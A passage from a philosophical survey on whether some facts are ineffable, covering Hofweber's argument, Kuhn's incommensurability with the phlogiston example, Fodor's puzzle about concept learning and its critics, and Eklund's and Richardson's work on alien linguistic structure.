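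The reply about the man's possessions does not remove the worry. Suppose some people's only language is the simple arithmetic described earlier, which has no way to write "5 − 7 = −2". Suppose it also gains words for "every", "fact" and "effable" that work as internalism says ours do. These people can use the same argument to conclude truly, in their language, "every fact is effable". Yet we can state a fact that they cannot. Hofweber could say that their sentence does not mean what ours means, so its truth does not show that they can state every fact. But aliens with a richer language could say the same about our sentence. If a sentence is true in every language that contains suitable words, however poor the language is, its truth is little evidence of how much the language can express.

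A critic could also accept that "that" clauses name nothing but reject Hofweber's truth conditions for "everything". A longer conjunction covering the sentences of every possible language would still imply each English instance, so it would support the inferences we need from "everything" while leaving the effability thesis open. Hofweber's conjunction is simpler, but the truth conditions of the longer one would not change whenever English gained a new word. The longer one would also fit how we seem to talk, since "The visitor said something that no English sentence can express" does not sound like a contradiction. On Hofweber's reading, that sentence could not be true, at least if we can refer to every object.

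Hofweber replies that the critic must talk about what alien sentences express to describe the longer conjunction, and that our talk of content already has the inferential reading. But this assumes the truth conditions that the critic is questioning. The choice between the two conjunctions therefore depends on how much weight simplicity should have in a theory of English. Simplicity in a theory of English is a weak basis for ruling out forms of thought that no human being has. The argument may show that "there are facts we cannot state" is the wrong way to describe a limit on our minds, but it does not show that we have no such limit.

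### A realist argument for the same conclusion

Hofweber thinks that anyone who takes facts to be independent of us should expect some of them to be ineffable. Filcheva argues instead that the natural realist picture of how minds relate to the world requires us to reject ineffable truths, whether we lack a form of representation or the content to fill it. If she is right, we can reject ineffable facts without becoming idealists.

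She argues separately that the idea of a structurally ineffable truth is incoherent, starting from Kant's idea that nothing can be a representation, in thought or in language, without logical form. Hofweber cites her work as an argument against structural ineffability that differs from his own. An argument of this kind could work even if "that" clauses turned out to name propositions. But besides showing that every representation has some logical form, it must rule out forms that humans cannot use, and the honeybee argument was meant to make us expect such forms.

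Filcheva also draws on Kant's principle that reason requires us to seek a unified description of reality. A realist can accept this as a rule for inquiry and still doubt that reality must be unified in a way we can grasp. If reality is independent of us, our need for a unified description does not guarantee that one is available.

Filcheva still allows for something ineffable. She suggests that the explanation of why anything exists at all may be an aspect of reality that we could grasp only through non-conceptual insight. This is compatible with Hofweber's thesis, which covers only facts. But an explanation usually has the form "one thing is so because another is." If the explanation of existence has this form, it is a fact, and Filcheva would have to say either that we can state it or that some facts are ineffable. If it does not, we need to know what makes it an explanation.

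## Concepts that resist translation but can be learned

Davidson's claim that no language is untranslatable is plausible only if translators may learn new words and concepts. Such learning is central to Kuhn's view that two communities can have concepts with no equivalents in each other's languages, and that members of either can still learn to think as the other does. If he is right, failure to translate a thought is weak evidence that we cannot understand it. But his view needs an account of how people can learn a concept they cannot express by combining concepts they already have, and Fodor argued that such learning is impossible.

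### No common measure

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, applied the word to scientific theories in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck had already used it in the 1920s to contrast medical thinking with scientific thinking.

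Kuhn came to the idea as a physics student in the 1940s, when he found passages in Aristotle's physics that read like nonsense and could not believe that Aristotle had been so foolish. The passages made sense once he stopped taking "motion" to mean only change of place. Aristotle's word also covered growth, changes of quality and coming into existence, so a falling stone and a growing oak were both examples of motion.

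Feyerabend defined incommensurability in terms of logic, calling two theories incommensurable if no prediction deduced from one could agree with or contradict a prediction deduced from the other. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian may both predict that a ball will fall. But the Aristotelian means that the ball's impetus will push it towards its natural place, and the Newtonian means that gravity will pull it towards the centre of the Earth. This argument seems to prove too much, because both can see the ball on the floor, and a third theorist who predicted that it would float would be wrong by either standard.

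Most discoveries do not change our concepts. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives Kuhn's example of Boyle's law, which scientists could state with the notions of gas, pressure and volume they already had. Newton's theory, by contrast, required new concepts.

In his later work, Kuhn concentrated on how theories classify things. Words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" are kind terms, and he thought they obey a no-overlap principle, which says that two kinds in the same vocabulary cannot share members unless one kind includes the other. Every dog is a mammal, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. Kind terms carry expectations about how their members will behave, so anything that belonged to two rival kinds would be subject to conflicting laws.

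In Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, the sun is a planet and the Earth is not. Copernicus reversed this. If we read "planets orbit the sun" in Ptolemy's vocabulary, it implies that the sun orbits itself. Ptolemy's followers had to give up their own concept of a planet to use Copernicus's, because they could not add his to theirs.

Kuhn concluded that some of Aristotle's propositions are "simply ineffable" in our vocabulary. But he had learned to think them, so they are not ineffable for human beings. In Gäb's terms they are at most weakly ineffable, as "your computer has just crashed" is in ancient Greek. The Greeks could have added the missing words, but Kuhn thought that adding Aristotle's words to ours would disrupt the classifications we already use.

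Strößner (2021), in *Conceptual Learning and Local Incommensurability*, turns part of this idea into a definition. Two languages are incommensurable if some pair of possible objects can be told apart in one but not in the other. Suppose one language has words only for colours, and another has words for colours and shapes. Speakers of the first must describe a red ball and a red brick the same way, so nobody can translate "red and round" into it, but anything said in the first language can be translated into the second. Translation can therefore fail in only one direction, and a visitor might be able to express all our concepts even if we could not express all of the visitor's.

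This definition leaves out something Kuhn cared about. Copernicans could tell apart all the bodies that Ptolemy's followers could. Jacob McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, grants that we can translate the Greek word for "planet" well with a phrase that covers the same bodies. But we cannot go on doing astronomy with that grouping, because its members do not behave alike under our laws.

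### Why no modern word replaces "phlogiston"

Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible things contained and released as they burned. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold no more phlogiston. The theory also held that metals contain phlogiston. A metal that turns to powder when heated has lost its phlogiston, and heating the powder, called a calx, with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restores the metal. When Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually well, he called it dephlogisticated air, because it seemed to have room for more phlogiston than ordinary air. Antoine Lavoisier called the same gas oxygen and argued that burning things take it out of the air.

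Suppose we now try to translate "phlogiston" into modern chemistry:

- "Hydrogen" fits some passages, because some chemists identified phlogiston with the inflammable gas that metals give off in acid. But pure charcoal gives off no hydrogen when it burns.
- "Whatever a burning thing releases" fits charcoal, which releases carbon dioxide. But a metal that turns to calx takes something in from the air, and need not release anything.
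- "Lack of oxygen" makes sense of much of the theory, because things that were supposed to lose phlogiston generally gain oxygen. But nobody can collect a lack of oxygen in a bottle.

We could translate the same word differently in each passage. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed something like this, arguing that Priestley was sometimes referring to oxygen when he said "dephlogisticated air". McDowell reports that Kuhn agreed that we can often identify what the old chemists were referring to, but thought this was only a first step towards understanding them. A reader who saw "hydrogen" in one sentence and "lack of oxygen" in the next would not know why Priestley had used the same word for both, or why he thought one claim supported the other.

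We could instead add "phlogiston" to modern chemistry as a new word, but it belongs to a different way of classifying substances. Phlogiston chemists thought a metal was a compound of calx and phlogiston, which made the calx the simpler substance. In modern chemistry, iron is an element and its calx is a compound of iron and oxygen. Kuhn held that adding the old term, with everything it implied, would change "what it is to be an element and a good deal else besides".

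The mismatch affects only part of the language. Priestley and Lavoisier meant much the same by "burning", "air" and "atmosphere". McDowell points out that long before Lavoisier had the concept of oxygen, he suspected that burning bodies absorbed part of the atmosphere. He could use words his opponents understood to ask which part it was, although neither side yet had the concept needed to answer.

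The propositions of phlogiston theory are hard to translate into modern chemistry, but the theory was false and most of them are untrue, so they are not examples of facts that modern chemistry cannot state. Facts that earlier chemists could not state are more relevant to ineffability. In 1750 no chemist had the vocabulary to state that rust contains oxygen, although it did. Some facts were therefore beyond every existing human language for a time, and people later learned to state them.

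### Describing the untranslatable in English

Davidson thought Kuhn's success as a historian counted against Kuhn's own theory. Kuhn explains in modern English what earlier scientists meant, and his readers understand him. The philosopher Hilary Putnam complained that it is incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length.

*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) sets out the argument behind these complaints. Suppose someone argues in English that another language cannot be translated into English, and gives examples by stating in English what its words mean. Each example is then a translation, which refutes the conclusion.

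Sankey accepts this argument but denies that it applies to Kuhn. Kuhn claimed only that certain groups of terms have no translation into the vocabulary of a rival theory. That vocabulary is a small part of English, and we can use the rest to discuss both theories. Feyerabend, for instance, explains in English how the impetus theory defined impetus, which was supposed to keep a thrown object moving. He then argues that nobody could construct this definition from the principles of Newtonian mechanics. He can argue this without expressing the meaning of "impetus" in Newton's terms.

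Kuhn avoids contradicting himself this way, but he concedes a lot to Davidson. If English as a whole can express what "impetus" and "phlogiston" mean, these words show only that one part of English cannot express what another part can, not that some concepts are beyond English.

Kuhn replied that his readers are learning a language, not reading a translation. A translator replaces the words of a text with words from a language that existed before the work began. An interpreter, in Kuhn's sense, may start with one language and a text they cannot understand, and ends up knowing two languages. Whether the second can be translated into the first remains an open question. A historian who spends thirty pages showing how chemists used "phlogiston" is teaching readers a language, and can do so in English even if English had no equivalent for the word at the start.

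Sankey gives several reasons to think that we can understand a language without translating it. Infants learn their first language when they have no other to translate it into. Bilingual people do not normally translate in their heads as they talk. And the first person to translate between two languages must have understood both beforehand. Feyerabend similarly replied to Putnam that adults can learn a language from scratch, as children do.

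The principle of charity does not require translation either. An interpreter learning a language by living among its speakers can assume that they are mostly right without first translating what they say. Sankey adds that we should not extend this assumption to scientific theories, because many past theories were badly wrong. A historian who assumed that most claims about phlogiston were true would misunderstand them. Davidson could accept this, since he allows for errors we can explain, and scientists who disagree about phlogiston still agree about ordinary things such as candles and jars.

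Sankey also answers Davidson's claim that we cannot separate truth from translation. He imagines a linguist who has mastered Alien, a language with no translation into English. The linguist notices that Alien speakers can attach a predicate, T, to the name of any sentence, and that they are entitled to assert the result exactly when they are entitled to assert the original sentence. The English words "is true" work the same way, so the linguist can recognise T as the Alien word for "true" and say in English that some Alien sentences are true, even though English cannot express what those sentences mean.

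Because the linguist has learned Alien, the example shows that a language could be untranslatable and still make sense to a human being, which Davidson seems to rule out. The example does not help with Hofweber's visitor, because no human being can learn to understand the visitor's untranslated sentences. So the case for or against ineffable facts depends more on what we can learn than on what we can translate.

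### Shared reference

Another objection to Kuhn is that two theories can be about the same things even if their words differ in meaning. According to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed, people can fix what a word refers to by pointing at a sample and naming it. The word still refers to the same thing even if their beliefs about the sample turn out to be false. If this theory is right, Priestley and Lavoisier could have been disagreeing about the same gas.

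Sankey himself raises this objection. He thinks rival theories may resist translation, but we can still compare them wherever their terms refer to some of the same things. In a 2018 article that McDowell discusses, he argues that this makes incommensurability much less of a problem.

McDowell replies that Kuhn admired the causal theory but saw limits to it. Kuhn thought it worked well for individual bodies, such as Mars and the Moon, and nearly as well for gold. People in many cultures could recognise gold, and they kept applying the word to much the same samples after chemists discovered its atomic number. One act of pointing may be enough for a proper name. But if someone points to the moving needle of a galvanometer and says that electric charge is moving it, a learner will not know how to apply the term to a thunderstorm. Gravity or a magnet can also move the needle, so the learner needs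 to see a range of cases and learn what to contrast them with.

Because kind terms depend on such contrasts, scientists can change what a term refers to by changing the contrasts. McDowell, following Kuhn, calls this redubbing. For some chemists in 1750, water was an element and had to be liquid. After the chemical revolution of the 1780s, water was a compound that could also be solid or gaseous, so "H2O" covers ice and steam as well. McDowell concludes that to refute Kuhn with the causal theory, a critic would have to show, for each of Kuhn's examples, that no redubbing took place.

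This is convincing for "planet", because the sun left the category and the Earth joined it. It is less convincing for "water", because people kept using the word for the same rivers and rain, and everyday English still distinguishes water from ice. McDowell accepts that many of the same samples continued to count as water. Sankey's main point also holds, since partial overlap in reference is enough for many comparisons. Kuhn could agree, because he repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable.

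Shared reference also affects whether failing to translate a sentence would leave us unable to state a fact. "Dephlogisticated air makes candles burn brightly" and "oxygen makes candles burn brightly" involve different concepts. But if both terms refer to the same gas, and we divide facts as coarsely as Hofweber does, the two sentences state one fact. If we couldn't translate the first sentence, we would then lack one way of thinking about that fact but could still state it, much as Loar says of Mary before she leaves her room.

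### Fodor's puzzle about learning

If Kuhn's historian can learn a concept that no phrase in their own language expresses, we need to know how. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish three versions of Fodor's argument that this kind of learning is impossible, which he published between 1975 and 2008. The versions share these steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what the concept is and testing them against evidence.
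2. A learner can test only hypotheses that they can already represent.
3. The correct hypothesis must express the concept that the learner is trying to learn.
4. So the learner could already express the concept.

In a typical experiment, people look at coloured shapes and try to work out which ones are "daxes". A dax might be anything small or red. A participant who discovers this has built the hypothesis from the concepts "small", "red" and "or". Fodor would say that the participant has learned which concept goes with the word but has not gained the power to express anything new. If all daxes shared a property that the participant could not represent, the right hypothesis would never occur to them.

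Fodor also argued that very few ordinary words have definitions in simpler terms. If we cannot build the concept of a carburettor from other concepts, and cannot learn it as a basic concept, it must in some sense be innate. He accepted that an experience might trigger an innate concept, and that a knock on the head might even produce a new one, but he would not call either learning, because neither the experience nor the knock would be evidence for anything.

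If the argument works, human biology determines which concepts we can ever learn. A historian can learn Aristotle's concept of motion only because human minds could already express it. If the visitor has concepts that our minds could not already express, we cannot learn them, however much we are taught.

### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first step. She thinks children can learn how new words relate to one another before they know what any of them mean. She compares this to climbing a chimney by pressing against its sides while still building them. In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, Clatterbuck and Gentry describe her main example, how children learn the whole numbers.

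Carey argues that young children begin with two ways of keeping track of quantity, neither of which can represent seven exactly. One is exact but handles only up to three or four objects. The other handles large collections but only approximately, so it distinguishes 5 from 6 much more easily than 25 from 26.

Children first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list. Between the ages of about 24 and 30 months, they learn what "one" means. They hand over one toy when asked for one, but when asked for two or three, they hand over an arbitrary number greater than one. They learn "two" six months to a year later, and "three" some months after that. Then, at around three and a half, they suddenly understand the rest of the numbers in their list. Carey thinks they have noticed an analogy between moving to the next word in the list and adding one thing to a collection.

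The philosopher Georges Rey objects that a child who notices this must already have the concept of one more, the concept Carey is trying to explain. Jacob Beck replies that the child may have a procedure for matching words to collections without having any thought about how it works. The child sees that adding one thing to one thing makes two and adding another makes three, and the general idea emerges from comparing these cases with the list.

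Beck's reply removes the circularity if a child can follow a pattern before being able to think about it, as children do when they learn grammar. But Carey does not specify exactly how the analogy produces a new concept. Rule and Piantadosi point out that whether she has explained real concept learning depends on which analogies the child could already draw.

### Changing the space of features

Clatterbuck and Gentry try to supply a mechanism, using simple methods from machine learning. They represent each object as a point in a space whose dimensions are features, such as height and weight. Similar objects are close together, and a natural concept is a region of the space. They assume that such a region must be convex, meaning that anything directly between two members is also a member. Without some such restriction, learners could not work out from a few examples where a concept ends.

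A learner who could only mark out new regions in a fixed space would be confined to the groupings that the space made natural. Clatterbuck and Gentry therefore suggest that learning can change the space itself. Suppose a learner records two features, x and y, and hears people call some objects A and others B:

| Label | x | y | z = x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 9 |
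| B | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 0 | −3 | 9 |

In the original space, the Bs form a ring around the As. The point halfway between the first two Bs is (0, 0), which is in the middle of the As, so B is not a natural concept. No straight line separates the two groups either. Now suppose the learner replaces y with a new feature, z = x² + y². Every A has a z of 1 and every B has a z of 9. The straight line z = 5 separates the groups, and the point halfway between any two Bs is on the B side.

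The change also leaves the learner unable to tell the last two Bs apart, because they differ only in y and the new space puts both at x = 0, z = 9. A concept that depended on whether y was positive or negative would have been natural in the old space but is unavailable in the new one. Clatterbuck and Gentry call two systems of concepts incommensurate when the natural concepts of one are not natural concepts of the other. By this definition, one small change has moved the learner to a system incommensurate with its old one.

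The labels prompted the change, and Clatterbuck and Gentry think words often do this for people. A child who groups animals by appearance will put whales with fish. Hearing adults call both whales and dogs "mammals" gives the child a reason to look for a feature they share. In an experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues, people learned to approach one kind of imaginary alien and flee from another. Those who also heard the nonsense names "leebish" and "grecious" learned faster and made fewer mistakes, although both groups had equal practice.

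Fodor could object that z is not a new concept, because it can be defined from the old features as x² + y². Clatterbuck and Gentry accept that, mathematically, there may be no real difference between changing the space and learning a complicated rule in the old one. They reply that the two affect later learning differently, because someone who treats z as a basic feature will judge different things to be similar and will form different concepts from then on. This is a good account of how Kuhn's revolutions might feel from the inside and why they are hard to reverse, but it does not show that a learner can come to express something that no formula in the old features could.

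### How much of a concept a learner already has

Rule and Piantadosi reply to Fodor more directly. They agree with him that learning cannot increase what a mind could express with unlimited time and memory, but for Deutsch's reason, that human minds are universal computers. If every concept is a computation, as they assume, a human mind with unlimited time and memory could already express every concept.

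They also deny that the basic elements of thought have to be concepts. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. Similarly, the concept of a carburettor may consist of simpler computations even if it has no definition in terms of other concepts. A learner could then build hypotheses from these parts and test them without already having the concept.

Rule and Piantadosi think that learning does extend what we can express, because real minds have limited memory. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once cannot directly form a concept that takes six. But it can make two groups of three symbols, name each group, and then combine the two names. By repeating this process, a learner can form concepts that were far out of reach at the start. In Hofweber's terms, these concepts were only de facto out of reach, because more memory would have been enough to form them.

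Finally, they reject Fodor's assumption that a learner either has a concept or lacks it. They propose a measure:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total amount of information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the amount that the learner still has to get from outside. The text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information, illustrates the difference. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if someone types all of it, so it starts with almost none of that information. A program with one unlabelled button for each of the nineteen chapters can also display the book, but it starts with nearly all of the information and needs only the order of the chapters, which takes about 57 bits.

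This explains the disagreement with Fodor. If having a concept means being able to reach it eventually, then a word processor has always had the text of *The Hobbit*, and infants have the concept of a carburettor. Carey remarks that nobody would deny that infants have concepts in this sense, because any concept that people acquire must have been a possible result of their development. But this is a strange use of "have", and it leaves out what a teacher or a book contributes.

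The measure can also be negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that our intuitions about space and time may make relativity harder to learn, so that we need more information to learn it than it contains. A mind can therefore learn a concept that is very foreign to it.

### Whether the learnable concepts have a boundary

On this measure, a concept is completely closed to a learner if no amount of information would produce it. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of indigo buntings, which learn to navigate by watching the night sky. That learning mechanism could never produce the concept of a carburettor. They think human minds, being universal, have no such limit.

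That conclusion depends on the assumption that every concept is a computation, and that running the computation in one's own mind is enough to have the concept. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean more than following rules mechanically, as the man in the Chinese room does. They claim that people can construct, carry out and analyse practically any computation. But their evidence is that people learn to use programming languages and other universal systems, so it faces the same objection as Deutsch's argument, that people can carry out a computation without understanding it. If having a visitor's concept of a moth's echo requires having the experience, their argument would also have to show that we could have that experience by running the right computation.

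Changing a feature space has a more definite limit. If two objects have the same x and the same y, no feature calculated from x and y can distinguish them, however many labels a teacher provides. People can often get around this limit by building an instrument that measures something new, but an instrument does not by itself give us a way of thinking that we lack.

The children Carey describes also have the advantage of being around adults who already understand the list of numbers. Someone had to develop the concept without such help, and these accounts explain less about how that happened. The teacher need not be human, since chess grandmasters have learned some concepts from a machine. But the learner still has to be able to use what the teacher provides.

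Most of these examples also concern kinds, properties and quantities. A structurally ineffable fact would require a new way of putting a thought together, and learning to group objects differently does not provide one. Rule and Piantadosi mention Christopher Viger's proposal that we can learn words such as "and" and "or" entirely from rules for using them, without first having concepts that define them. If this is right, a visitor could teach us the rules for a connective that no human language has. Learning to follow those rules might give us a new form of thought, or only skill at following them.

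## Languages built differently from ours, and naming without understanding

Chemists who learned to think about phlogiston and children who learn to count acquire new concepts, but they still use nouns, verbs and sentences. In *Alien Structure* (2024), Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, asks whether a language could lack even these, and argues that there could be languages whose expressions have kinds of meaning that no human language has. He also thinks reality might have a structure that only such a language can present.

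*Three Kinds of Alienness* (Eklund, 2024) retells the story that opens the book. An explorer returns from a distant planet whose inhabitants have successful science and technology. Their words are not nouns, verbs or adjectives, and logicians' devices such as names, predicates and quantifiers cannot capture their sentences. The explorer learned the language and taught some of the inhabitants ours. They learned when to say each of our sentences, but could not believe that the simple ones were ever true, because they found it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties.

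Unlike Hofweber's visitor, these people succeed in teaching a human their language. A language can be alien in Eklund's sense and still be learnable by humans, so its existence would not by itself show that any fact is ineffable.

### What makes a language alien

Eklund calls one language alien relative to another if its structure includes a category of expression, or a way of combining expressions, that the other lacks. Predicate logic, for example, is alien relative to propositional logic because it builds its simplest sentences from names and predicates, whereas the simplest sentences of propositional logic have no parts. A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to all familiar languages, and thoroughly alien if it builds its sentences from alien kinds of expression instead of familiar ones.

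A language can have strange words or unusual grammar and still be built from familiar kinds of expression. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, and to things that are blue and not observed before then. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund points out that a language full of such words would be hard to learn, but "grue" is still a predicate. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund discusses a language from a Jorge Luis Borges story that has no noun for the moon but has a verb, "to moonate", and describes moonrise over a river with a sentence like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This language still relies on verbs, which we know well.

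Eklund's main argument is that human languages already use many different kinds of expression, and it would be "something of a miracle" if they had used every possible kind. This gives us some reason to expect that there are more, but full coverage may be less unlikely than he suggests. The words "and" and "not" are enough to define every connective that makes the truth of a whole sentence depend only on the truth of its parts, so a language with just those two words can express all such connectives without any unlikely coincidence. "Because" doesn't work like this, though, and we don't know whether some larger set of devices would be enough for everything. Eklund also admits that his argument supports only additions to familiar languages. He is inclined to believe in thoroughly alien languages too, but he needs other reasons for that.

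Examples of languages built differently from ours are hard to find. Following Frank Ramsey, Peter Sullivan considers sentences that consist entirely of expressions of one type, which would have to be very different from any type we use. He treats a string of our own names, such as "Socrates Plato", as nonsense. But Eklund points out that even "Socrates Plato" could be a sentence meaning that Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, in which case it is a familiar sentence with a word left out. A language that looks alien may therefore be a familiar one in disguise, which Eklund calls the disguise objection. We can suspect that a supposedly alien sentence is an ordinary one if he explains it in English, and doubt that it means anything if he explains it in the alien language. He replies that this makes it difficult to argue by example, but does not show that alien languages are impossible.

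Mahant admires the book, but his doubt about outward form comes from its own argument that even maps, which look nothing like sentences, may express the same kinds of propositions as English. We then need another way to connect a language's sentences with their contents. Mahant suggests that this may require studying the conventions and mental capacities of the language's users.

Conversely, familiar sentences might have an alien structure. Eklund considers this possibility for AI systems that learn language through general learning mechanisms instead of a special language faculty. He calls the idea speculative and sees no reason why such a system could not learn English with its ordinary structure. But he thinks it is less safe to assume that a language the system developed for itself would have that structure.

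### Describing and presenting

An obvious objection to alien structure is that Eklund has written a book about it in English. He answers by distinguishing describing from presenting. We can describe alien structure in English as the kind of structure alien sentences have words for, but to present it we would need sentences that are themselves built in the right way.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, explains the difference with an example from Eklund. Suppose the letter "A" is a complete sentence that means the same as "Socrates is wise". Both sentences are true in the same circumstances, but only "Socrates is wise" has one part for Socrates and another for being wise, so only it displays an object having a property. Philosophers say the longer sentence represents the fact more perspicuously. Similarly, "There are no dinosaurs" may be more perspicuous than "The number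 of dinosaurs is zero", which gives the impression that there is an object called zero. At best, our descriptions of alien structure would be like "A", in that they could be true without displaying that structure.

Eklund himself has doubts about perspicuity. On one account, a true sentence is perspicuous if each of its parts corresponds to a part of the fact it states. In *Varieties of Alienness*, Eklund objects that nearly every simple truth would then be perspicuous. If an emerald is grue, there is presumably a fact made up of the emerald and grueness, and "the emerald is grue" matches it. More structure may not always be better, either. Eklund suggests that God might use a single unstructured sentence for each class of possible worlds, and that such a language might reflect the structure of reality better than ours. In that case "A" could be the more perspicuous sentence.

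Eklund could instead say that a language presents a structure if it can state truths about it. Then, as the explorer's hosts believed, our simple sentences would be untrue wherever reality had only alien structure. This does not worry him much, because the alien structure might be confined to parts of reality that no human sentence tries to describe. He also allows that reality might have both kinds of structure, or that it might have neither and both languages could describe it equally well. In that last case, someone who speaks only English may lack a way of talking but not miss any facts.

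### Borrowing the angels' word

Piggybacking means letting a word of our own refer to whatever somebody else's word refers to. Suppose an angel who speaks an alien language uses the word "flurg". We could say, "Let F refer to whatever the angels refer to with 'flurg', if it refers at all." People name things this way all the time. A detective can call whoever robbed the grocery store yesterday "Pete the Robber" and talk about him without knowing who he is. If we can do the same with every alien word, it seems our language can represent whatever the angels' language can.

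Eklund replies that even if F refers to the right thing, we do not represent it the way the angels do. F would be like "A", a label that does not show the structure of what it stands for.

F may also fail to refer. Gottlob Frege thought that predicates refer to entities that no name or descriptive phrase can refer to. Many philosophers reject this as an account of English, partly because the phrase "the referent of the word 'horse'" seems to refer to such an entity. But even if the theory is false of English, it could be true of some other language. Eklund, in *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, notes that the same objection applies there, since for any alien expression e we can say "the referent of e". But he adds that it may be easier to accept that we cannot say how alien words relate to the world than to accept this about our own. If "flurg" relates to the world in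 some way other than reference, then the angels do not refer to anything with it, and our stipulation gives F nothing to stand for.

We could give up on F and start using "flurg" itself. Eklund has no objection, because he never claimed that humans could not speak an alien language. But he warns that we might only be parroting it. People whose own language had no questions could learn to repeat "Is it raining?" without asking anything.

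### Giving our words the right structure

Richardson accepts that simple piggybacking fails. If the trouble is that F lacks the right structure, he proposes to supply one, starting with the symbols themselves. The letter "A" consists of an upside-down V and a crossbar. We could let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the upside-down V for being wise, and let the fact that they are joined represent that Socrates is wise. "A" would then display an object having a property just as well as the English sentence "Socrates is wise" does.

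Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map. It is a function h that satisfies:

h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∗′ h(b)

Here a is the crossbar, b is the upside-down V, and the operation ∗ joins them into a letter. The function takes a to "Socrates" and b to "is wise", and the operation ∗′ joins words into a sentence. We get "Socrates is wise" whether we assemble the letter and then translate it, or translate the parts and then assemble the sentence.

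Suppose the angels write a circle with a dot in the middle. Richardson introduces "CO" to stand for whatever that symbol refers to. A dot can be stretched into a C, and the circle matches the O, so there is a map from the angels' symbol to ours. He concludes that the shape of our symbols does not prevent them from displaying alien structure.

He is right about the shapes, but we can find Socrates and wisdom in the letter "A" because we already know what it means and have an English sentence to map it onto. We know only the shape of the angels' symbol, so we can't learn whether its dot means anything by itself by matching it with a C.

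Structure-preserving maps are also easy to find. The function that maps every whole number to 0 preserves addition, because 0 + 0 = 0, but it erases every difference between the numbers. We would need a map that preserves the structure that matters, and we don't know which structure that is.

Richardson next considers logical form, the structure of what a sentence says, which may differ from the structure of its symbols. "Socrates is wise" seems to have two parts, and "Socrates instantiates wisdom" seems to have three. If the fact has only two parts, the shorter sentence is more perspicuous. But if we count whatever binds the fact together, and the relation of instantiation does the binding, the longer sentence is more perspicuous. Richardson calls what we are counting the dimension of perspicuity. He thinks we could stipulate that the longer sentence has the logical form of the shorter one.

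He then suggests doing the same for the angels, by stipulating that F has the same logical form as their word. This might amount to adopting the alien language, so he also offers a weaker version, in which F only has to preserve whatever makes the angels' word perspicuous. He admits that he cannot construct the map, because he would have to state the alien structure in his own terms. But he argues that if the stipulation works, human languages can represent anything that any language can.

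### Whether such a stipulation can succeed

Richardson expects readers to find this too ambitious. He grants that it may be impossible in practice but says it is unclear what would make it impossible in principle.

Part of the answer may be that structure is harder to borrow than reference. A name only has to pick something out, and the facts about the robbery can settle who Pete the Robber is. An expression's structure depends partly on how it combines with other expressions. Suppose two chess players agree that one pawn will move the way some piece moves in a game neither has ever seen. Their agreement may determine which moves are legal, but neither player can make a legal move with that pawn except by luck. Similarly, we might manage to give F an alien logical form without being able to use F in any way that reflects that form.

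We might not manage even that, judging by a possible reply to a different stipulation in Eklund's draft. Suppose we introduce "S" as an unstructured sentence that says the same as "snow is white". One could reply that this always fails, and that "S" only looks unstructured. If we understand "S" by way of "snow is white", it is natural to think that it inherits that sentence's structure. F faces the same problem, because we understand it by way of an ordinary English description, "whatever the angels mean by 'flurg'".

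Even if the stipulation succeeded, it would not clearly refute Eklund. English would then contain an expression with a structure no human language had before, so by his definition English would have become an alien language. Richardson could reply that English could always have taken on such expressions. But that is a claim about what English could become, like Davidson's claim that every language is translatable if we may add new words and concepts. Eklund can accept it, since his explorer learned an alien language.

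### Understanding the borrowed word

Richardson agrees that people who borrowed the angels' words would be missing something, but he thinks it would be a kind of understanding rather than a kind of language. Someone understands "The cat is on the mat" directly if, on hearing it, they entertain or believe that the cat is on the mat. They understand it indirectly if they know, believe or perceive that the utterance means that the cat is on the mat. Philosophers disagree about which of these is linguistic understanding, and Richardson recognises both. He argues that we could understand alien utterances indirectly, but probably not directly.

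He therefore proposes a new definition, on which a language is alien if understanding all of it directly takes cognitive resources that we don't use to understand familiar languages directly, or uses familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. His example is a language that speakers can understand directly only by forming mental images. Humans can form such images and might learn the language, but it would still be alien to us if we don't need mental images to understand English. In a more extreme case, a connective that human minds could not grasp might join two ordinary sentences. The combined sentence would be alien even though both halves were familiar, and its content might be structurally ineffable.

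Richardson's definition offers an answer to Mahant's question about how to connect sentences with contents, which is to look at the speakers' minds. The definition also assumes that a language determines which mental resources its speakers must use, which Richardson acknowledges is controversial. One person might understand a sentence by picturing something, and another might understand it without any picture. In his draft, Eklund considered a similar approach, on which "Socrates Plato" is only superficially alien if every possible user of it would think "Socrates stands in this relation to Plato", but he was not sure how attractive he found it.

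The claim that we could understand the angels indirectly is also weaker than it sounds. To know that "Gras ist grün" means that grass is green, a person must be able to think that grass is green. For an alien sentence, we have nothing to put after "means that". We could say that it means whatever the angels mean by it, but anyone can say that about any sentence in a language they have never studied. Richardson points out that people can know the meaning of "water" without knowing anything about hydrogen and oxygen, but those people can also recognise water, ask for it and say what it is good for. Someone who knows only that "flurg" stands for something a bit like an object can do very little with the word.

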